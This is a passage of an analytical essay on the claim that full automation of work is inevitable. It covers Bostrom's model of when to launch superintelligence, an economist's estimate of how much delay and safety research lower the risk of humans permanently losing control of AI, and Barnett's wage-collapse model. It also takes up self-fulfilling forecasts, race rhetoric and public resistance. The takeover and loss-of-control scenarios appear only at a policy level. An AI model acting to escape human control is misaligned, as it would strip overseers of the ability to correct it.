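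That model compares launching now with never launching, so it gives no reason to prefer this year to next. Bostrom therefore adds the possibility that safety research lowers the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year. Waiting the first year lowers it by 4 percentage points. In Bostrom's basic setup, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch, so waiting that year also takes away 2.5 percent of a person's 80 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, or 2 points. Waiting is still worthwhile in the second and third years. In the fourth, the gain would be about 2 points and the loss 2.2, so the best delay is three years.

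The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly death rate of 1 in 40. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but it is more than three times the actual rate of 0.76 percent, because most people's deaths are decades away. With the actual rate, the best delay in this example rises from three years to eight, or slightly less after accounting for aging during the delay. Bostrom's simplification therefore makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

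Bostrom also considers dividing the wait into two stages, before and after a superintelligent system exists. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they can test the real one. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that point, then fairly fast progress for about a year. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

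This supports building the technology sooner, but not using it everywhere as soon as it works. It also requires developers to pause just when using the system would be most profitable. Bostrom thinks small changes in the length of that pause probably matter more than equally small changes in when the system first exists. If so, a supplier that helps finish the system a few days sooner matters less than whoever controls its release.

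The best date also varies from person to person. In the example above, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while a healthy 20-year-old should be willing to wait around 15 years. Bostrom points out that sick or poor people also have more reason to want an early date.

One critic objected in an online discussion that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This matters because Bostrom himself writes that if people expected other medicine to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people could expect to live that long.

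The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. So people can oppose haste out of self-interest, even if they give no weight to future generations. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and warns in its online introduction that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

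### What a year of safety research buys

Bostrom has to assume a rate at which safety improves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what happens if a regulator doesn't know that rate. Gan distinguishes two dangers. A system in use can go wrong in any month, so slower progress adds months of exposure. Training a more capable system is dangerous at any speed. Delay therefore makes people safer only if researchers use the time to reduce these dangers.

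Gan's scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator wants to limit the danger in each month, but also wants to delay no stage by more than a year because a rival might catch up.

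Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. The plan is therefore impossible if safety research is much less than 60 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

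In one plan that works, the developer first spends all its computing power on safety and then follows its original development schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for that schedule instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this plan meets both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two.

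The 75 percent figure is a judgment, and someone with Barnett's view of the risk would start with a much lower one. If the total risk were 1 percent and the plan reduced it in the same proportion, the plan would remove about 0.89 percentage points. That is only slightly above the 0.76 points at which a year's delay breaks even, even if losing control meant that everyone died.

### The medical dividend

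The break-even assumes that automation by itself ends deaths from disease. The founders think the link is much less direct. In *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that the world economy is too small to support the medicine they hope for. Extending life beyond 120 years would need treatments such as machines that repair cells, and new industries to supply them.

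Penicillin is one of the founders' examples. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it did little for patients until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. Engineers used methods they had developed for making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. The founders expect that medicine will likewise be able to use factories and supply networks that AI workers have built for other purposes.

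This makes the promise of cures more believable in the long run but less immediate. Mechanize currently works on software, and Barnett and colleagues don't expect automated programmers to produce medical breakthroughs directly. An 80-year-old who dies while AI workers are building those factories gains nothing from full automation.

A long wait between full automation and the cures it brings doesn't necessarily make it less valuable to automate a year sooner. If cures always came 20 years after full automation, moving automation from 2050 to 2049 would move the cures from 2070 to 2069 and prevent a full year of deaths from the diseases they cure. But some of the wait may depend on other things, such as new power plants or changes in the law. If automating a year sooner brought the cures forward by only six months, it would save half as many people, and the break-even would fall to 0.38 points.

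Clinical trials could be one such obstacle. Amodei has speculated that AI will design better drugs and that trials may then take about a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The founders would agree, but a larger economy doesn't remove every other barrier either. Researchers may have to follow patients for many years to find out whether a treatment adds ten years to their lives.

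The penicillin case also shows how much a directed effort can achieve without full automation. Once the American and British governments made the drug a priority, companies went from making laboratory quantities in 1941 to making enough for the Allied armies by 1944. Nearly five million children a year still die before the age of five, mostly from causes that medicine can already prevent or treat. A richer world could save them, as the founders say, but the world could also save them by using its existing wealth differently.

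### Why wages could collapse

People also need some way to pay for the cures. Barnett (2025) estimated in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages have a one in three chance of falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c. L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A measures technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c. Since a is less than 1, each additional worker adds less than the one before.

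AI that can do every job counts as labor in this formula. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase, using illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

| What grows a hundredfold | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Labor, through AI workers | 16 times as high | Fall by 84% |
| Capital | 4 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Labor and capital | 63 times as high | Fall by 37% |
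| Labor and capital, while technology also doubles productivity | 126 times as high | Rise by 26% |

One critic of the article thought AI was better described as capital, which has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution. That description fits as long as people still have to direct the machines. Under full automation, AI would also do the directing, which would make it a substitute for workers.

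Barnett accepts that technology could keep wages rising for many years, even after such AI is in wide use. But he argues that physical limits will eventually stop technology from improving, since even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. With land still scarce, wages would then fall toward the cost of running an AI worker, which may need less energy than a person.

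This is a reason for pessimism about the very distant future, but it has almost no bearing on the next 20 years. The one-in-three estimate depends on a different possibility, that AI workers will multiply much faster than railroads, factories and other capital. Barnett calls it a guess. He also points out that his estimates are about wages, not welfare, because people could live on dividends, government support and charity.

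### Life without wages

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published two weeks after *The future of AI is already written*, develops that last point. The founders expect most people to become much richer as their wages collapse, and they cite the decline of child labor as a precedent. Farm children once started work as young as five because their families couldn't afford to support them otherwise. Machines made families richer, children went to school, and governments banned most child labor. The founders think later generations may regard adult work as we now regard child labor.

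But children could stop working because their parents earned more and cared about them. After full automation, adults would need someone else to support them. The founders expect governments to provide much of this support. They cite a rise in public social spending in rich countries from less than 10 percent of national income a century ago to between 15 and 35 percent today.

The founders' other precedent is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. Citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. The founders write that after full automation, everyone could be in the position of a Qatari citizen, with thousands of robots working for each person instead of migrants.

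However, Qatari citizens owe their wealth to their state's enormous gas reserves as well as to other people's labor. The state keeps most of its benefits for citizens, and migrants in the same rich country get much less. Under full automation, people's legal rights would determine whether they lived more like the citizens or the migrants, and automation wouldn't provide those rights.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost about $40 trillion a year, or roughly three quarters of federal revenue after it had grown tenfold. The government could afford this, but much of its revenue now comes from taxes on wages, with about a third from payroll taxes alone. If wages collapsed, Congress would have to tax capital far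 more heavily to keep revenue growing with the economy.

The founders admit that people with almost no property could live dreary lives or even starve. They consider the danger small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but fewer than one person in five lives in a high-income country. Their assurance about income therefore does not cover most of the people they count in their argument about cures.

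### Whether anyone would have to share

Drago doubts that the assurance holds even in rich countries, because full automation could leave every government as free to neglect its people as the rulers of many oil states are.

Norway, an obvious counterexample, shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969. This suggests that good institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are in place beforehand, which is also a reason not to hurry full automation.

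Pensions are among the largest government expenses and go mostly to people who no longer work, which gives some support to the founders' claim that the rich lack the power to end redistribution. But pensioners vote, and the workers who fund pensions expect to be old one day. The rich also still need workers and soldiers. So present welfare states don't show how much people could claim if votes were their only remaining source of power.

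Drago also uses Barnett's earlier writing to argue against him. In *It's not just the incentives*, Barnett argued that people are selfish by nature, and that the best a society can do is channel their selfishness toward the common good. An employer who needs workers has a selfish reason to pay them. Drago argues that once nobody needs workers, their survival depends on the generosity of whoever holds power. He also asks how people whose wages don't cover food could buy life-extending treatments.

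The abundance that Barnett expects is a good answer to the fear of mass starvation. The world economy now produces about $110 trillion a year. If it grew tenfold, 1 percent of it would give each of 8.2 billion people about $1,340 a year, or $3.67 a day, which is more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Sharing that 1 percent would be enough, provided that food stayed cheap. But Barnett's own article describes a distant future in which food is no longer cheap because AI systems have taken over the land.

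But people who live on 1 percent have no way to demand 2 percent or to stop a later government from taking it all away. *Life after work* leaves out a warning that Barnett gave about this danger in January 2025. In a passage that Drago quotes, he wrote that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that AI "may well be negative for human welfare" if that happened.

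### What delay would change

A later date wouldn't reduce every harm of full automation, and its effect on workers depends on whether automation also spreads more slowly. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. If machines take over all jobs in five years, only an eighth of workers retire in that time, and the rest have to leave work early. Over 20 years, half retire. Starting the same five-year change in 2050 instead of 2040 would only move the hardship to a different group of workers.

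If Barnett's model is right, delaying automation can't prevent the eventual loss of wages, but it could leave people with more property when that happens, provided their government saves in the meantime. A government that invested 2 percent of national income every year at a 5 percent return would own assets worth about a quarter of a year's national income after 10 years and about two thirds after 20.

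Bargaining power is harder to preserve. While people still have influence, they could use it to pass laws that guarantee them a share of the machines' output. But a later government could repeal those laws, and by then strikes would have no effect because nobody would need the workers. Delaying automation may therefore only postpone the loss of bargaining power.

Some problems may also be easier to solve after advanced AI arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues for early preparation, considers the objection that people should make AI safe first and leave the other problems to it. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, searching for them without it today has limited value. Leaving a problem to AI works if the problem can wait, but making the AI safe can't wait, and neither can deciding who controls it, because whoever controls it may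 not want to reopen that decision.

Barnett makes a similar distinction when he argues that preventing an AI takeover now would only postpone the loss of human control. But postponement can be very valuable by his own standard, because he gives priority to people alive today. Without new medicine, they have about 40 years left on average, so if a harm is delayed by 80 years, nearly all of them will have died of other causes before it arrives.

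## Whether claims of inevitability make themselves true

The date of full automation may depend partly on how many people expect it. If engineers, investors and governments act on the belief that it is coming, the claim that it is inevitable could help bring it about.

Robert Merton, whom the founders quote on simultaneous discovery, named this effect in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. He defined it as a false belief that leads to new behavior that makes the belief true. His example was a sound bank in 1932. Customers hear a rumor that it is about to fail and hurry to withdraw their savings. If the bank keeps a tenth of its deposits in cash and customers ask for a fifth in one morning, it can't pay them all. The bank fails, and the customers conclude that the rumor was true from the start.

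Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. If economic forces would produce full automation even if nobody expected it, the founders have made a correct forecast, though the forecast may still hasten the outcome. Full automation isn't inevitable if it will come only because enough people believe it must, since people who believed something else could have avoided it. Researchers can't rerun history to find out which is true, but they can look for the steps by which a claim would take effect.

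| Who acts on the claim | What they do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Join companies that automate work | Recruits who would otherwise have stayed away, and whom the companies could not easily have replaced |
| Investors | Pay for development sooner or on a larger scale | Funding that rises because of the claim and buys faster progress |
| Rivals | Speed up because they expect others to | Developers or governments that would have gone slower if they had trusted the others to do so |
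| The public and lawmakers | Stop resisting | People who hear the claim and then want fewer limits on AI than similar people who don't hear it |

### Engineers and investors

Drago thinks Mechanize insists that full automation is inevitable to help it recruit in a field where talent is scarce. He calls the belief the company's "most effective recruiting tactic" but offers no evidence that anyone has joined because of it. Mechanize could test this by sending engineers hiring notices with and without the claim and comparing the replies. Its salaries of up to $500,000 suggest that it needs more than this belief to attract staff.

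Even a very persuasive essay would probably do little to hasten full automation by recruiting engineers. In the illustrative figures for Mechanize, an engineer whose job would otherwise have gone unfilled brings full automation forward by about 53 minutes over ten years, so ten such recruits would bring it forward by less than nine hours. Belief in inevitability would matter far more if most engineers would otherwise refuse the work.

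The evidence about investors is also thin. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of the language of AI executives, finds that they present AI as the inevitable culmination of technological progress and promise prosperity for everyone. It interprets this as a way to justify immense investment. Such an analysis can show what a text encourages readers to conclude, but not whether anyone invested more because of it. Even investors who think full automation is certain need a reason to expect a particular company to profit from it.

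Investors can be wrong about the profits and still hasten the technology. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, people rightly believed that railways were the future and bought shares in far too many of them. Many lost a lot of money, but the country's network more than doubled in six years.

### A forecast that became a plan

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that an industry worked to fulfill. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years.

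By the 1990s the chip industry was planning around Moore's law. A new generation of chips needs finer optical equipment, purer materials and new design software, usually from different companies, and none of these is much use without the others. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes three years early, and loses its customers if it finishes late. American chipmakers, later joined by those of Europe and Asia, therefore published roadmaps that listed what each generation would need and when, up to 15 years ahead. Each company could then invest on the assumption that the others would be ready. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

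Kevin Kelly treated the steadiness of Moore's law as a sign that nobody could change it, but keeping it going took growing effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If companies had hired fewer researchers and density had doubled every three years instead of every two, a thousandfold improvement would have taken 30 years instead of 20.

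Belief in continued progress in computer chips could change when advances arrived, but it couldn't remove physical limits. Progress slowed in the 2010s as components became extremely difficult to shrink, and the international semiconductor roadmap ended in 2016.

The founders' claim would make a poor roadmap. Suppliers can prepare for a doubling every two years, but they can't work out from "eventually" what to deliver or when. A leading laboratory's announcement of a capability for a particular year is more likely to make itself true, since chipmakers, power companies and sellers of training tasks can all plan for that year.

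### Talk of a race

A claim about what rivals will do can change their behavior even if it gives no date. In the game of trust, a developer goes slow only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two thirds. Suppose two developers both put that chance at 70 percent, and then a widely believed claim that nobody will ever slow down lowers their estimates to 60 percent. Both speed up, and each sees the other do what the claim predicted. The same thing happens among depositors in Merton's bank run. In a prisoner's dilemma, the claim wouldn't change what the developers do, because both would have gone fast anyway.

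Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, examined this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of racing and of somebody winning. They argued that talk alone can start a race, discourage cooperation, and make developers feel too insecure to spend time on safety. They wanted governments and researchers to present AI as something for countries to develop together for the common good.

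In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this concern to the United States and China. He saw little evidence that the Chinese government had been in an all-out race to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and he warned that American talk of such a race could provoke one. The effect of this talk so far is hard to measure because governments rarely reveal what they would have done if they had feared their rivals less.

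In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead. The US Defense Department started its own program that year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade, and Britain started one too. None of these programs produced anything close to human intelligence, and the field lost much of its funding. Fear of a rival had helped to persuade governments to spend more, but the technology wasn't ready. Today's AI is far more capable, so spending driven by the same fear might now speed up progress.

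Expectations can also shift toward restraint. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies quickly agreed with him in public. Such statements would make no difference if developers were certain to race regardless of what they heard from one another. But if each developer would slow down provided it trusted the others to do the same, an insider who says that slowing down is impossible may be making it harder.

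### Whether people stop resisting

People sometimes come to like an outcome more when they think it is likely. Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Supporters of both parties rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed likelier, even if he was the opposing party's candidate, but nonpartisans didn't. In a second experiment, 203 students read that there was some chance, set at one of five levels, that their tuition fees would rise or fall. When the change was large, students rated it as more desirable the likelier it was, even if it was an increase.

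Most people care about their jobs at least as much as students care about fees, so they might adjust to automation in the same way. But this evidence comes from questionnaire ratings, and someone who has come to see a likely outcome more favorably may still vote against it.

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) suggests that a forecast only partly reconciles people to a change. She surveyed people just before and just after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a ban on smoking in places such as restaurant patios in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case people rationalized the change more once it was in force, although they had known for some time that it was coming. Ontario smokers, for example, played down what they had lost. Before the ban they said they did about 15 percent of their smoking in the affected places,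 but afterwards they remembered doing only about 8 percent there. On this evidence, having machines already doing the work may reconcile more people to automation than any prediction could.

A forecast that leaves some doubt can make people more hostile to what it predicts. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told participants that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. Participants who also read that the government would definitely introduce them liked the idea more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it probably would, but might not, liked it less. The founders call full automation certain but admit that people can delay it, so their readers might react either way.

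No published experiment seems to have compared how much regulation people want when told that AI is inevitable and when told that it isn't. The closest is a randomized survey that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. People who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed, and the groups wanted much the same policies. Menon calls Americans' beliefs about the risk "stubborn". If a difference of 34 years hardly affects these beliefs, calling AI "inevitable" may not affect them much either, but the experiment varied only the arrival date.

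Nat Kendall-Taylor, who heads the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, is more confident that such language matters. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between 2022 and 2024. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (2026), Kendall-Taylor concludes that people who hear that AI is unstoppable give up on controlling it, so that "prophecy produces itself". He gives no figures for the size of this effect. He complains that supporters of regulation talk this way too. He quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a "rushing stream", nearly the same image the founders use for history.

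Many people evidently believe that advanced AI is coming and still want to control it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Very few respondents expected that expert-level or superhuman AI would never be developed, but nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. The institute campaigns for such regulation, and the survey can't show whether people would want even more of it if they thought advanced AI was not inevitable.

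Lawmakers may respond to claims of inevitability by giving up on a pause but not on rules. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, at which most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. She argues that their accounts of AI's future made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American. At the first hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal rejected a pause because, he said, the world wouldn't wait. But four months later he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a license. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, draw on manifestos to argue likewise that believing AI's course is fixed narrows the policies people consider. Neither study can show how the senators would have acted if they had heard different witnesses.

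### When the claim backfires

Merton also described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes people's behavior. The founders' claim could become one if it alarmed enough people.

Some audiences have become hostile to predictions about AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that graduates in Florida booed a speaker who called AI the next Industrial Revolution, and cites a Gallup survey in which only 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. The same month, graduates in Arizona booed the former Google chief Eric Schmidt when he told them AI would affect every profession. In *L'intelligence artificielle en quête de récit*, the business professor Fréry attributes part of this hostility to the stories AI's promoters tell. He points out that an invention needs public acceptance to spread, so a story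 that angers people can delay the technology it promotes.

The graduates may have been booing AI itself or their job prospects, rather than the suggestion that they had no choice. Devlin (2026), who leads an institute at King's College London that studied the pushback, reports similar resistance in Britain in *Down with AI doom*. She thinks the lack of choice is part of the reason, and describes people as increasingly frustrated at having no say in how companies shape the technology. *Reactance and future narratives*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that people resist when they feel somebody is threatening their freedom, but may not react to a future they have heard about all their lives because it feels like a fact.

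Public warnings have led governments to act before. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) traces how quickly politicians responded to two public statements about the dangers of AI in the spring of 2023. By November 2023, 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models, and by May 2024, 11 countries and the European Union had agreed to set up a network of safety institutes. The first statement had asked for a six-month pause. About 60 percent of Americans supported the pause in a poll, but no leading developer carried it out.

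Public opinion can be strong without having much effect. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when voters don't treat an issue as a priority, officials and lobbyists decide it, and that in the United States they are currently likely to favor acceleration. A claim that automation is inevitable could therefore help bring it about by convincing people who dislike AI that protesting is a waste of time, even if it didn't make them like AI any better.

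### Why recruit for the inevitable?

Drago objects that if the founders really believed full automation was inevitable, they wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. He compares them to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to John Calvin, who believed in predestination but kept preaching.

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar objection, which they called the idle argument. Cicero gives it in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

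The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this conclusion. He argued that some outcomes are fated together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, that doesn't mean he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, a patient may be fated to call a doctor and recover because of it.

This is a good answer to Drago. Calvin taught that God uses preaching to bring the chosen to faith. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". An engineer can likewise believe that full automation is certain and that engineers will have to build it.

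Yet Chrysippus's answer conflicts with some of what the founders have written. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", but Chrysippus rejected the idea that an outcome will happen whether or not people act to bring it about. If full automation depends on engineers' work, it won't happen if all of them refuse. The founders need the more modest claim that enough people will always be willing to do the work, so any single refusal or ban can only postpone full automation. They can then say, without contradicting themselves, that people's choices affect only when it arrives, and ask for help bringing it about sooner.

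But this more modest claim is a prediction about what people will choose, and the founders' essay is an attempt to influence that choice. If some engineers would refuse the work as long as they thought refusing could succeed, telling them it can't makes the prediction more likely to come true.

### The founders' motives

The essay ends with a hiring notice, and several critics doubt that the founders reached their conclusion by reasoning alone. In the forum discussion, the critic who hoped for better coordination called the essay an example of how clever people who do harm persuade themselves that they are heroes. The critic guessed that people who stake their careers, fortunes and status on replacing workers will try hard not to see that they have a choice. As evidence, the critic noted that the essay omits Barnett's 2023 hope that AI might help people prevent a gradual loss of control.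 Another participant argued that if the founders really thought full automation was good, they would have spent most of the essay on its benefits.

Others in the discussion defended the founders. One thought the length of each part was only trivial evidence of what they believe. Another had the impression that the founders held similar views well before they started the company, which would mean the job didn't produce those views. Barnett replied that he had changed his mind on various questions, but by less than the critic inferred.

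People who already want full automation are the most likely to found a company that pursues it, so a match between their opinions and their business is not evidence of rationalization. A change of opinion after they had something to gain would be better evidence. Barnett's failure to mention his earlier reason for hope in 2025 is slight evidence of such a change, but the omission may only reflect the essay's short length.

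If people come to like whatever they think is likely, as Kay, Jimenez and Jost found, the founders may be glad about full automation partly because they had already decided that it was coming. This bias could also affect someone who owns no shares in the company.

None of this refutes the founders' argument, because a person with a selfish motive can still be right. Readers can check whether two inventors filed papers for the telephone on the same day, but they have to trust the founders more on the choice of examples, where the commercial interest is a good reason for caution. The essay considers only two technologies that people have held back, nuclear power and human cloning, and dismisses both as counterexamples. Katja Grace and her colleagues, who had no such commercial interest, found many more technologies that people have held back.
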